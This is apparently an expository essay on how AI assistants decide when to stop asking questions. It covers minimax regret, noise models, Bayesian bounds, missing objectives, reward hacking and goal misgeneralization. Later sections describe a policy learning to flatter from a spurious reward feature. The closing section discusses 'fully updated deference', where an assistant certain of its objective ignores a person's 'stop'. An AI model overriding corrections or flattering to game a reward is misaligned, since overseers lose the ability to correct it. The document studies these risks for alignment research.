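If the assistant allows for mistakes with a noise model such as Bradley–Terry, no answer rules out any weight. Minimax regret therefore stays at 4 even if the person picks A over B a thousand times in a row. An assistant with a threshold of 1 would never stop asking, and one that ran out of questions would choose C whatever the person had said.

To make progress, the system has to leave out objectives that are possible but very unlikely. It can take the worst case over a credible region, which is a set of objectives that contains a chosen share of the posterior probability, such as 95%.

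Suppose that each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and that every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After one "A over B", the probability that B is really the better plan is

P(w < 0.375) = (0.375 × 0.1) / (0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.9) = 0.0375 / 0.6 = 6.25%

When B is better, A falls short by 3 on average, so A's expected loss is 0.0625 × 3 = 0.1875. A 95% region cannot exclude all the weights below 0.375, because they hold more than 5% of the probability. If the person picks A a second time, that probability falls to about 0.7%. The region can then exclude them all, so A's max regret over the region falls to 0 and the assistant stops.

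If the assistant repeats the question until one of the two plans is two answers ahead, it asks 2.4 questions on average and picks the wrong plan 1.2% of the time. This is a small version of Wald's sequential test. An assistant that weighs the value of information against the burden of asking again would stop after the first "A", because a "B" would only cancel it out and A would still have the higher mean value.

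More than one region holds 95% of the probability, and the choice of region can greatly change the max regret. After the single answer "A over B", the weights from 0 to 0.3 hold exactly 5% of the probability. If the assistant leaves those out, A's max regret over the remaining weights is 1.2. The weights from 0.075 to 0.375 also hold 5%, but if the assistant leaves those out instead, A's max regret is still 6. Leaving out the weights where the chosen plan does worst lets the assistant say that the person loses at most 1.2 with 95% probability, but it ignores the people who would lose the most.

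The kind of mistake matters as well as the rate. Under Bradley–Terry, one answer of "A over B" leaves a similar probability, 6.9%, that B is better, but an expected loss of only 0.08. Most of the mistakes are made by people whose w is close to 0.375, and they lose little when they choose wrongly. Someone with w = 0 would pick A only about once in 400 times. Misread labels and misclicks don't become rarer as the stakes rise, so a system that relies on Bradley–Terry can badly underestimate the expected loss from them.

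### When the same mistake comes back

The second answer was informative because the mistakes were independent. Suppose instead that one person in ten misreads the plans and makes the same mistake every time. Asking the same person again would then add no information. After four answers of "A", an assistant that assumed independent mistakes would put the probability that B is better at about 0.009%. The correct probability would still be 6.25%, and A's expected loss would still be 0.1875.

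Asking more people doesn't help if they share a bias. If a confident tone leads every annotator to overrate a response, a thousand comparisons will increase the system's confidence in the wrong objective. It helps more to vary whatever might be causing the mistake, for example by swapping the order of the plans, describing them differently or asking about a gamble that involves only A. Even then, answers to similar versions of a question should carry less weight than independent answers.

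Asking people to compare gambles can also introduce systematic error. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) considers people whose choices follow cumulative prospect theory, meaning that they distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently. A system that models them as maximising expected utility can exclude their true preferences even though they answered honestly.

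An assistant can also choose questions that favour a seller. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests a simulated shopping assistant that asks which of two features matters more. The assistant certifies a product if the worst-case regret after the answer is at most 0.05, and otherwise asks a second, neutral question. In 40 test cases, neutral first questions led to a certificate 34 times, and questions targeted for a sponsor only 16 times. After the second question, mean regret in the targeted cases was 0.0008, the same as when the first question was neutral.

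In that test, the regret check protected the buyer from a bad choice of questions but required an extra question in 60% of the targeted cases. The certificate assumes an honest answer and an exactly correct utility function, so it does not protect against wording that misleads the buyer into a wrong answer.

### A budget for mistakes

If a designer can put an upper limit on the number of wrong answers a person will give, the system can keep a worst-case guarantee without a prior. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes such a method, published by Bertsimas and O'Hair in 2013. The method gives each past answer a yes-or-no "flip" variable, which lets the system treat a limited number of answers as wrong. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) sets the limit as a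 percentage of the answers.

If the assistant allows for one mistake, a single "A over B" rules nothing out, and minimax regret stays at 4. A second "A over B" brings it to 0, since at least one of the two answers must be right. To allow for k mistakes, the assistant needs k + 1 answers in favour of the same plan, which takes at most 2k + 1 questions. The guarantee is then as strong as the original, provided the person makes at most k mistakes.

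*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* limits the total size of the errors instead of their number. When the person picks x over y, the system concludes only that u(x) > u(y) − ε, where ε is the error in that answer. The errors across all answers may total at most Γ. With Γ = 1, "A over B" means that 16w − 6 is above −1, so w is above 0.3125 and A's max regret is 1. If the person picks A again, the two errors can't both exceed 0.5, so A's max regret falls to 0.5.

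To set Γ, the paper suggests treating the errors in a person's valuations as draws from a bell curve, which makes the budget grow with the square root of the number of questions. This calculation lets errors in opposite directions cancel, but in the interview each wrong answer uses up some of the budget and no answer restores any. If people keep making mistakes of a similar size at the same rate, their total size will eventually exceed the budget. This is probably a minor problem for interviews of about ten questions, the length the method is meant for.

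A limit on the total size of the errors suits people who waver between nearly equal options, because it doesn't allow for answers that reverse a strong preference. It handles accidental answers poorly. For example, if someone with w = 0 clicks on A by mistake, the error is 6, so a budget of 1 excludes their objective, just as the strict feasible set did. A limit on the number of errors covers that case, but the system must then also consider that the person may have given an answer that reverses their strongest preference.

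Under either limit, the feasible set can still become empty if the person makes more or larger mistakes than the designer allowed for. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) tries both kinds of limit and finds that the best guaranteed value falls as the tolerated error grows.

### Giving doubtful objectives less weight

Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini listed robustness to contradictory answers among the main requirements for practical preference elicitation, and criticized the minimax regret methods they reviewed for lacking it. Their method, in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015), looks for an objective that fits the answers well but need not fit all of them.

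Adam and Destercke keep the regret calculation but attach a confidence level, α, to each answer. An objective that contradicts the answer gets a "possibility" of 1 − α instead of being ruled out. The system calculates max regret at each level of possibility and takes a weighted average. With α = 0.7, one answer of "A over B" gives the weights above 0.375 a possibility of 1 and the rest 0.3. A's max regret is 0 over the fully possible weights and 6 over all of them, so its score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If the system multiplies the possibilities, a second answer of "A over B" lowers the score to 0.09 × 6 = 0.54.

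When answers contradict each other, every objective has a possibility below 1, and the gap between 1 and the highest possibility measures how inconsistent the answers are. Doubtful objectives still count towards regret, so the system can ask questions that expose a contradiction.

Adam and Destercke tested this on 200 simulated users choosing among 30 options. The users answered at random 30% of the time, so about 15% of their answers were wrong. The system stopped when it detected an inconsistency, when its calculated regret reached zero, or after 15 questions. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary minimax regret.

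| Confidence in each answer (α) | Mean true regret |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.105 |

Allowing for wrong answers more than halved the average loss but didn't restore the guarantee, because the calculated regret is no longer an upper limit on true regret once the person has made a mistake. The method is most useful as a warning, and a designer still has to decide how to respond to it.

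Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, give up the worst case over objectives altogether. They keep a posterior and define the pairwise expected regret of x against y as

PER(x, y) = E[max(0, u(y) − u(x))]

The system finds each option's highest expected regret against any single rival, and picks the option for which this is lowest. It asks the person to compare that option with its strongest rival, updates the posterior, and can stop when the lowest value falls below a threshold, such as a percentage of its starting value. With w uniform, A's highest expected regret is 1.125, against B, so the assistant asks "A or B?". If the person answers "A" and that answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the value falls to 0.1875.

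This score equals the expected loss for A, but it can be lower for other plans because it compares a plan with the same rival at every weight. C scores 1.33 against A, but its expected loss is 2.125 because B is a better alternative than A when w is low. A designer who wants a limit on expected loss should therefore calculate it separately.

Bourdache and colleagues tested the Bayesian method on 50 problems in which the system had to choose a set of items from 100 without exceeding a weight limit. The simulated users gave wrong answers 24% of the time. From the sixth question on, the recommendation in three quarters of the problems was worth at least 95% of the best possible one. A minimax regret method that treated every answer as correct stopped sooner, but its recommendations never exceeded 94% and were at or below 90% in three quarters of the problems. This is expected, since each wrong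 answer shrinks the feasible set and makes the remaining regret look small. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the simulated users made mistakes in the way it assumes.

Bourdache and colleagues also describe an approach by Sauré and Vielma that is closer to a credible region. It replaces the feasible set with an ellipsoid that contains a stated share of the posterior, and updates the ellipsoid after each answer.

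### How many answers it takes to be confident

Another approach, common in research on reward learning, does without a prior. The system uses a confidence set, built to contain the true objective with a stated probability, whatever that objective is. The system can then ask only where the set leaves real doubt.

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, study a system that receives one prompt after another and chooses two responses to each. It asks a person to compare them only if its uncertainty about the difference in reward exceeds a threshold. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, they prove that the number of questions is at most of order

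d² / Δ²

however many prompts arrive. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward. Δ is the gap, the smallest difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and any response that is worse, over all prompts.

The gap determines how precise the system must be to tell the best option from the next best. At w = 0.6, A is worth 6 and the runner-up, C, is worth 4.4, a gap of 1.6. At w = 0.38, A is worth 3.8 and B is worth 3.72, a gap of 0.08. The gap is 20 times smaller, so the bound is 400 times larger, even though choosing B by mistake would lose the person only 0.08. A stopping rule based on regret avoids the extra questions, because the system can stop once its uncertainty is below the loss the designer will accept. Ji and colleagues instead set the threshold from Δ, which a real system would not know in advance.

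In the paper's experiment with a language model, a practical version of the method needed about half as many human comparisons as standard training and performed as well. It labeled the remaining pairs with the model's own predictions. This saves human effort, but when the model is confident and wrong, its mistake becomes training data.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a bound that depends on the whole set of comparisons instead of on d and the smallest gap alone. They start with a fixed collection of response pairs and want the system to predict the preferred response in every pair. The main term is

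ρ* = min over λ of (max over z of V(z, λ) / (z · θ*)²)

- z is a pair of responses, described by the differences between their features.
- θ* is the true set of weights on the features, so z · θ* is the true difference in reward within the pair.
- λ is the share of questions that the system spends on each pair.
- V(z, λ) measures how uncertain the estimated difference for z remains, per question asked, when the system divides its questions in this way.

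The ratio is large for pairs that are close in reward and hard to learn about. The maximum picks out the hardest pair, and the minimum finds the division of questions that makes that pair as easy as possible to learn about. The number of labels is at most about ρ* times logarithmic factors, plus terms that barely depend on how close the pairs are in reward. Zhao and Jun also prove that no method can improve much on ρ*, provided the differences in reward are not too large.

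Suppose d pairs each depend on a different feature, and all have a reward difference of 1 except the last, whose difference is a small ε. A method that learns every feature equally well needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while one that concentrates on the undecided pair needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

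Here "gap" means the difference between the two responses in a pair, not between the best response and the runner-up. Zhao and Jun's main algorithm keeps asking until it is confident about every pair. In the four-plan problem, it would have to determine whether C or D is better, even though the answer makes no difference to the choice. Zhao and Jun defend this stricter goal by arguing that a reward model should do more than identify the best response. That is reasonable for a model that developers will reuse, but too strict for a system that has only one decision to make.

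Both results assume that one set of weights explains everyone's answers. Liu and colleagues describe real feedback as subjective and varying between annotators, so even a very narrow confidence set may describe an average that fits few of them.

### Checking after every answer

A system that decides when to stop has to check its evidence repeatedly, and this can break a guarantee even when the noise model is right. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is wrong 5% of the time if the system fixes the number of answers in advance and computes the interval once. If it recomputes the interval after every answer and stops at the first convincing result, the error rate can be higher, because each check is another chance to stop on a misleading result.

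Suppose someone can't make sense of the descriptions of A and B and picks at random. The system stops when the answers are so lopsided that chance alone would produce such a split less than 5% of the time. If it checks only once, after 20 answers, it needs a split of at least 15 to 5, which random answers produce about 4% of the time. If it checks after every answer, it stops as soon as the first six answers are identical, and the chance of a false result within 20 answers is about 11%. With no limit on the number of questions, it is certain to produce a false result eventually.

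Anytime-valid bounds solve this problem by holding at every check simultaneously. One way to build such a bound is to imagine that the system bets on the answers, starting with 1 unit of money. If a of the n answers so far were "A", it stakes a fraction (a + 1)/(n + 2) of its money on the next answer being "A" and the rest on "B". A correct bet doubles the stake, and a wrong one loses it. After n answers the system has

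2ⁿ / ((n + 1) × C(n, a))

where C(n, a) is the number of orders in which a answers of "A" can occur among n. If the person picks at random, the bets are fair and the money doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. A system that stops only when it has 20 units therefore keeps its error rate at or below 5%, however often it looks.

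The bound requires stronger evidence, such as eight identical answers in a row instead of six, or a 17 to 3 split after 20 answers instead of 15 to 5. It protects against random answers, but not against a bias that pushes every answer the same way.

Choosing questions based on earlier answers causes a related problem, because the confidence bound that Zhao and Jun use is valid only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers. Their main algorithm therefore ends by repeating all the questions from its main phase and fitting the final reward model to the new answers alone. This makes the bound valid but doubles the number of labels for that phase.

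A posterior doesn't need this correction. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek add up, over all rivals, the probability that the rival beats the current leader by more than a set tolerance, and stop when the total is at most 10%. The bound remains valid when the system chooses questions adaptively and stops early, because the posterior already accounts for all the answers. In their simulations, with a tolerance of 5% of the best option's value, the rule saved between 11% and 36% of the extra comparisons the system was allowed. When the rule ended the interview, the loss exceeded the tolerance at most 9.5% of the time. The simulated users said how many times better one option was than another, which is more informative than a simple choice.

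This kind of guarantee is an average over the prior. Suppose only 1% of people prefer B to A, and the assistant knows this. If it stops asking once an option is at least 95% likely to be the preferred one, it chooses A for everyone without asking any questions. It is then right for 99% of people but wrong for every person who prefers B. An anytime-valid bound also limits the error rate for each of those people, as long as the model of their answers is right. However, the assistant then has to question everyone to find them.

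## Whether the guarantee survives a missing objective or a new option

All three stopping rules measure loss against the objectives and options that the system can represent. Wrong answers can remove the person's true objective from the feasible set. That objective may also have been missing from the start, in which case even perfect answers cannot add it.

### A cost that no candidate objective includes

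Suppose the person picks A over B from descriptions that list only speed and care. As before, this puts w above 0.375, so the assistant takes A with a calculated maximum regret of 0. But plan A also involves showing the person's private messages to a contractor, which lowers the plan's value to them by 20, and no candidate objective has a term for privacy. If w is 1, A is worth 10 − 20 = −10 and C is worth 6, so the true regret is 16 rather than the calculated 0.

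Expected loss is 0 too, because A is the best plan under every objective in the posterior. A satisficing assistant that requires a guaranteed value of 3 would also accept A, because A seems to be worth at least 3.75. The assistant could narrow the range of w by asking more questions about speed and care, but it would learn nothing about privacy.

Omitting an objective affects regret only if the options differ on that objective. If all four plans exposed the messages, each would be worth 20 less and every regret would stay the same. But the guaranteed levels would also fall by 20, so D's would be −17 instead of 3.

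*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies the same cancellation in reward learning, where part of the reward may depend on the prompt but not on the response. For a finite set of candidate reward functions, it proves an error bound for fitting the differences in score between responses to the same prompt, and this bound does not depend on the shared part. Its bound for fitting each score separately includes a term that does not shrink with more data. Fitting differences is not always better, though, because with linear rewards the differences can be noisier.

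The designer can catch some omissions by having the assistant show the person the full plan before carrying it out. Someone who sees the line about private messages will probably object. That objection contradicts "A over B", which alerts the assistant to a problem. This works only if the description mentions the drawback and the person notices it.

### A plan that arrives after the questions

Now suppose the objective is complete, but a new plan E appears, which scores 4 for speed and 12 for care and so is worth 12 − 8w. The assistant still knows only that w is above 0.375. At w = 0.375, E is worth 9 and A is worth 3.75, so A's max regret is now 5.25. C's is 5.5, and E's is 6, because at w = 1 A is worth 10 and E only 4. The assistant therefore still chooses A, but minimax regret has risen from 0 to 5.25.

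The earlier certificate was correct for four plans but does not apply to five. If the assistant has kept the feasible set and can still reach the person, it can fix this with one question, "A or E?" The question splits the range at w = 2/3, and either answer brings minimax regret back to 0.

An accurate estimate of the objective would have applied to E without another question. If the estimated value of every option is within ε of its true value, the option with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the system can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. This bound holds for any list of options, as long as the estimate is equally accurate for the new ones.

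#### Learning the weights for heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* prioritizes an accurate estimate of the weights because that estimate remains usable when the achievable policies change with the patients, the supply of donor hearts and clinical practice.

The researchers asked people to compare the overall results of two hypothetical policies, described by six numbers such as the life years gained per donor and the survival rate on the waiting list. The policies did not have to be achievable. The system stopped asking once it had located the person's weights, scaled to length 1, to within a distance of 0.05.

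They also show when a regret bound does amount to an accurate estimate. If the options include every profile of six non-negative scores whose squares add up to 1, then

max regret = ½ × (largest distance between the estimated weights and any feasible weights)²

A max regret of 0.00125 over all these profiles is equivalent to an error of at most 0.05 in the weights. The designer can make a regret guarantee hold for new options by calculating it over every option that might become available, but the system then has to learn the whole objective.

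That takes more questions. After "A or B?", the assistant can choose among the original four plans without asking anything else, but it needs four more gambles to find w to within 0.025. In the heart-transplant study, 26 participants answered an average of 39.8 questions each, with a range from 17 to 74. People who dropped out did so after an average of 8.3 questions. Regan and Boutilier's system found optimal policies while about 68% of its uncertainty about the rewards remained.

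The extra questions seem worthwhile if the system will make many decisions or can't ask the same people again. For a single decision, it usually takes less effort to keep the feasible set and ask another question if a new option appears.

Accurate weights still don't protect against a missing objective. The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy on them. In simulations based on real patient records, this policy achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing US policy. Both figures measure value by the learned weights, so they would be the same even if people also cared about a seventh outcome.

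The researchers tested whether a weighted sum describes people's choices well. On ten new comparisons per participant, the learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% excluding those where the participant said the options were too close to call. For the 13 participants who had explained their answers in writing, the weights predicted 82.3%, while language models that were also given the explanations reached at most 79.2%. This is modest evidence that the weighted sum leaves out little of what people said, but participants only saw the same six outcomes throughout.

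### Why a low training error is not enough

Developers usually judge a learned reward function by how well it predicts comparisons, which can hide a large regret. Liu and colleagues explain in their review of RLHF that the reward model learns from one distribution of responses, but the policy trained on it produces a different one. Accurate predictions on the reward model's training distribution therefore do not guarantee that the policy will behave well.

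A low average error limits regret if every possible response is common enough in the training data. Suppose the reward model's average error on the training responses is e, and every possible response makes up at least a fraction p of them. The error on any single response is then at most e/p, so the regret from choosing the highest-scoring response is at most 2e/p. With four equally common responses and an average error of 0.01, regret is at most 0.08.

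With a million equally common responses, the same average error allows an error of 10,000 on one of them. If the model overrates a terrible response by that much, a policy that maximises the score will produce it every time. A language model can write far more than a million responses, and most never appear in the training data, so p is 0 for them and the bound doesn't limit their error.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes one way such errors arise. It models the learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature that annotators happened to reward:

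learned reward = α × acceptability + (1 − α) × spurious feature

Suppose α is 0.7. A plain response with an acceptability of 0.9 and a spurious feature of 0 scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A flattering response with an acceptability of 0.5 and the maximum spurious feature of 1 scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. The policy therefore learns to flatter, even though the learned reward mostly reflects acceptability. The paper includes an example in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate although the reward seemed predictive during training.

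### When people's answers mix means and ends

Sincere answers without slips can also lead to the wrong objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which is true might keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

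They show how much harm this confusion can do in a task with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it reaches an instrumental goal with a small probability ε and receives a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

If ε = 1/98 and M = 1,001, a full cycle lasts 100 steps on average, with 98 in the common state and one at each goal. It earns 1,000 in total, or 10 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

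A person comparing two short clips may prefer the one that ends at the instrumental goal because they know what comes next. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the expected value of continuing well from its final state, whereas standard reward learning assumes that people count only the rewards in the clip. They prove that if every comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals each state's long-run value, apart from a constant.

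In the example, the learned rewards are 0 for the common state, 980 for the instrumental goal and 991 for the terminal goal. The agent stays at the instrumental goal because that seems to earn 980 per step, while completing cycles seems to earn only 19.7. Its regret is 0 under the learned reward but 11 per step under the true reward.

A learned reward that is 98% true reward and 2% long-run value is enough to make staying look better than cycling, at 18.6 per step compared with 10.2. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing leads to the worst result once M is large enough and ε small enough.

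The theorem covers only this example, but the paper identifies two conditions that make a task vulnerable. High-reward states must be hard to revisit, and the agent must be able to linger in states with low reward but high long-run value. Both conditions hold in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder to reach a key. In an earlier experiment, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. A model of choice that includes people's expectations could reduce the problem, but separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult.

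### Treating the written objective as evidence

One response to a missing objective is to widen the set of candidate objectives. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does this for handwritten reward functions. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer, Alice, tests a robot on grass and dirt, and writes a reward that favours reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the written reward does not penalise, so a robot that follows the reward literally drives through it. A reward that did penalise lava would have produced the same behaviour in Alice's tests. The robot should therefore consider both rewards equally likely, even though Alice wrote only one of them.

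Write θ for the true weights. The method computes

P(θ | written reward) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β × V(θ)) / Z(θ)

V(θ) is how good the behaviour encouraged by the written reward would be in the training environment if θ were true. β represents the designer's skill at writing rewards. Z(θ) adjusts for how good the behaviour from other possible written rewards would be under θ. Calculating Z exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by sampling, or by treating the written reward as a set of demonstrations by the designer.

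The robot then plans cautiously, avoiding places where the plausible rewards disagree. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, such as maximising the worst-case reward of each state or of a whole trajectory, or comparing each state with a set of baseline features.

The same idea helps with plan A. Suppose the assistant adds a privacy penalty v that applies only to A and could be anywhere from 0 to 20. The person judged descriptions that did not mention privacy, so we can still infer from their answer that w is above 0.375, but we learn nothing about v. A's max regret is now 20 and C's is 4, so the assistant no longer reports a regret of 0. It takes C or asks whether the person minds a contractor reading their messages.

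To do this, the assistant needs some way to represent privacy. The robot has a ready-made feature for lava in two of the four versions of the lava experiment, and in the other two it must work from raw observations in which lava looks different. Planning cautiously with the inferred rewards did substantially better than following the written reward literally. But a robot whose sensors couldn't distinguish lava from dirt could not have avoided the lava. The same caution may also lead the robot to avoid harmless gravel.

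A designer can't solve the problem by allowing every conceivable objective. The heart-transplant researchers prove this for objectives whose only restriction is that more of each good thing is never worse. In the worst case, the number of comparisons needed to find the best outcome for two people with such objectives grows exponentially with the number of attributes. A candidate set has to be narrow enough to learn from, so it will always leave out some objectives.

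### Guarding against every reward that correlates with a proxy

A designer who can't list the missing features can instead assume how closely the available reward, called the proxy, tracks the true one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the two have a correlation of r in the situations a trusted reference policy visits. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over all rewards with that correlation. This is maximin, so the guarantee concerns improvement on the reference policy and does not limit regret.

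Scale the proxy so that under the reference policy its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Let m be the new policy's mean proxy score, and let χ² measure how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. If the true reward is in the set, and the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, then

true improvement ≥ r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

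Suppose the reference policy picks evenly among 100 responses, half of which score 1 and half −1, and r is 0.7. A policy that picks evenly among the 50 higher-scoring responses has m = 1 and χ² = 1, so the penalty disappears and the policy is sure to improve on the reference by at least 0.7. A policy that always picks the same high-scoring response also has m = 1, but its χ² is 99. Its true value could be 6.4 standard deviations below the reference policy's, because one response might be terrible without much effect on the correlation. As with quantilizers, the protection comes from spreading the choice over many actions that the reference policy already takes.

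Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method on simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring and tomato watering, and on an RLHF task. It had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. On the RLHF task, an ensemble of reward models gave only a limited improvement over the reference policy, and its worst-case result was worse.

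Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the pandemic task, for example, the proxy counts infections and the strictness of restrictions, while the true reward also includes political cost. This version did best when the worst-case reward used only the known features. It did worse when the reward included others, whereas the general version lost very little. Assuming a set of features therefore strengthens the guarantee if the set is complete, but weakens it if a feature is missing.

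The general guarantee still depends on r, and there is no principled way to choose it when the true reward is unknown. The researchers trained policies with several values of r and kept the policy with the best worst-case result. The selected values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across tasks. This method finds a policy that does well under the assumption it was trained with, but does not show that the true reward satisfies that assumption.

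### Minimax regret over training environments

Minimax regret can help with a different problem, goal misgeneralization, in which a policy learns the wrong goal even though its reward function is right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese.

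The uncertainty is about which mazes the mouse will face. Nobody answers comparison queries, and the researchers assume the reward is reliable in every maze. Their results therefore do not show that minimax regret protects a system whose objective is wrong.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes and elsewhere in the other 1%, and reaching it is worth 1. A policy that always goes to the corner earns an average of 0.99. If training has a tolerance of 0.01, meaning it stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best average, it can stop with this one. The policy fails completely if the cheese is never in the corner after deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that maximising expected value allows a policy that pursues the wrong goal if the share of training situations that clearly distinguish the two goals is no larger than the training tolerance.

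Minimax expected regret replaces the fixed mix of mazes with an adversary that chooses the mix where the policy loses most compared with the best possible policy. For the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary picks only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the regret is 1. By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum loses at most ε under any mix of the available mazes.

The experiments used three maze tasks: cheese in the corner, cheese that usually sits on a dish, and keys that a mouse collects to open chests. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes worked only when about 10% of them distinguished the goals in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. The strongest method, which edits difficult mazes to create similar ones and uses the best possible score for each, worked in all three tasks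 even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

In practice, the best possible score is rarely known. When the same method used the highest score so far as an estimate, it did worse than ordinary training on the key task. The mouse rarely got a high score by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the estimated regret for those mazes was small and the adversary seldom selected them. An incomplete list of rival policies causes the same problem.

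### When the system has nothing left to learn

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), proposed using uncertainty about the objective as a safety measure. If a system is unsure what people want, an attempt to switch it off is evidence that it is doing something wrong, so it has a reason to comply.

Researchers at MIRI object that this reason disappears as the system learns, a problem they call fully updated deference. If people know something about the objective that the system doesn't, it can do even better by learning it from them and then acting on its own judgement. Once it believes it has nothing left to learn, it has no reason to value a correction. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.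 It would ask people about the colour, but no answer could make it give up paperclips.

The four-plan assistant is in the same position once it knows that w is above 0.375. Suppose it knows that w is 1, and the person says "stop" just before it carries out A. A is the best plan under every objective it considers possible, so it must conclude that the person is mistaken. Switching to C would seem to lose 4 and gain nothing.

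Some defenders of the approach reply that this is harmless if the system has learned the true objective, since the correction would then be a mistake. They add that any system that learns from evidence must eventually give some objections less weight. This reply is fair if the system's candidate set contains the true objective. Critics are worried about the case where the set omits it and the system becomes just as certain of a false one.

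Another reply is to keep an explicit chance that the model is wrong. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 1% chance that A has a serious cost it can't represent. The person would say "stop" 90% of the time if there were such a cost, and 1% of the time by mistake if there weren't. After hearing "stop", the assistant calculates

P(missing cost | "stop") = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48%

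If the missing cost is 20, carrying on has an expected loss of 0.48 × 16 ≈ 7.6, while switching to C has an expected loss of 0.52 × 4 ≈ 2.1, so the assistant complies and switches. If it had started with a probability of exactly 0 that a cost was missing, no number of objections would have made it switch.

Learning can also remove this protection. Suppose the assistant has used similar plans three times without complaint, and it assumes that a hidden cost would have led to a complaint 90% of the time. It then puts the chance of a missing cost after "stop" at only about 0.1%, and carries on with A. But it may be misreading the evidence. If none of the earlier plans involved private messages, the lack of complaints is not evidence about privacy, just as Alice's tests were not evidence about lava.

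An assistant cannot easily judge which past cases are relevant to an objective it cannot represent. The designer can avoid relying on that judgement by keeping the probability the assistant assigns to a missing objective at or above 1%, or by making the assistant obey every "stop" regardless of its calculations. The designer has to add either restriction, because ordinary updating on the assistant's own model would not produce it.

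In this example, there is a 1% chance that the objective omits a harm. Obeying mistaken stops loses an average of 0.99 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 per decision, while obeying justified stops saves an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × 16 = 0.14.

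## How well language-model assistants judge when to ask

In the four-plan example, the designer gives the assistant the plans' scores, the possible weights and sometimes a prior. Someone who asks a language-model assistant to book a flight to London gives it none of these, so the assistant has to estimate what the person might want, how likely each possibility is and how much a mistake would matter. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that weighing a question's value against the burden of asking it usually works better than asking until the model reports high confidence. But this calculation depends on the accuracy of the model's estimates, and no one appears to have directly tested a worst-case rule in such an assistant.

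### Four estimates behind each decision

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an assistant that asks a question only if its expected gain exceeds its price. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a similar one called REVOIR. Both estimate the gain in four steps:

1. List the intentions that might lie behind the request. Dong's system usually starts from a fixed list, such as 15 diseases, while REVOIR has the model write five.
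2. Weight the intentions. In Dong's system the model states a probability for each. In REVOIR it scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the system rescales the scores to add up to 1.
3. Predict how a person with each intention would answer a question, then weight the intentions again as if the person had given that answer.
4. Score the possible actions under each intention, to see how much better the choice would be after the answer.

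Each estimate can be wrong. If the list of possible intentions leaves out the true one, the assistant may never ask about it, as with the loss of privacy under plan A.

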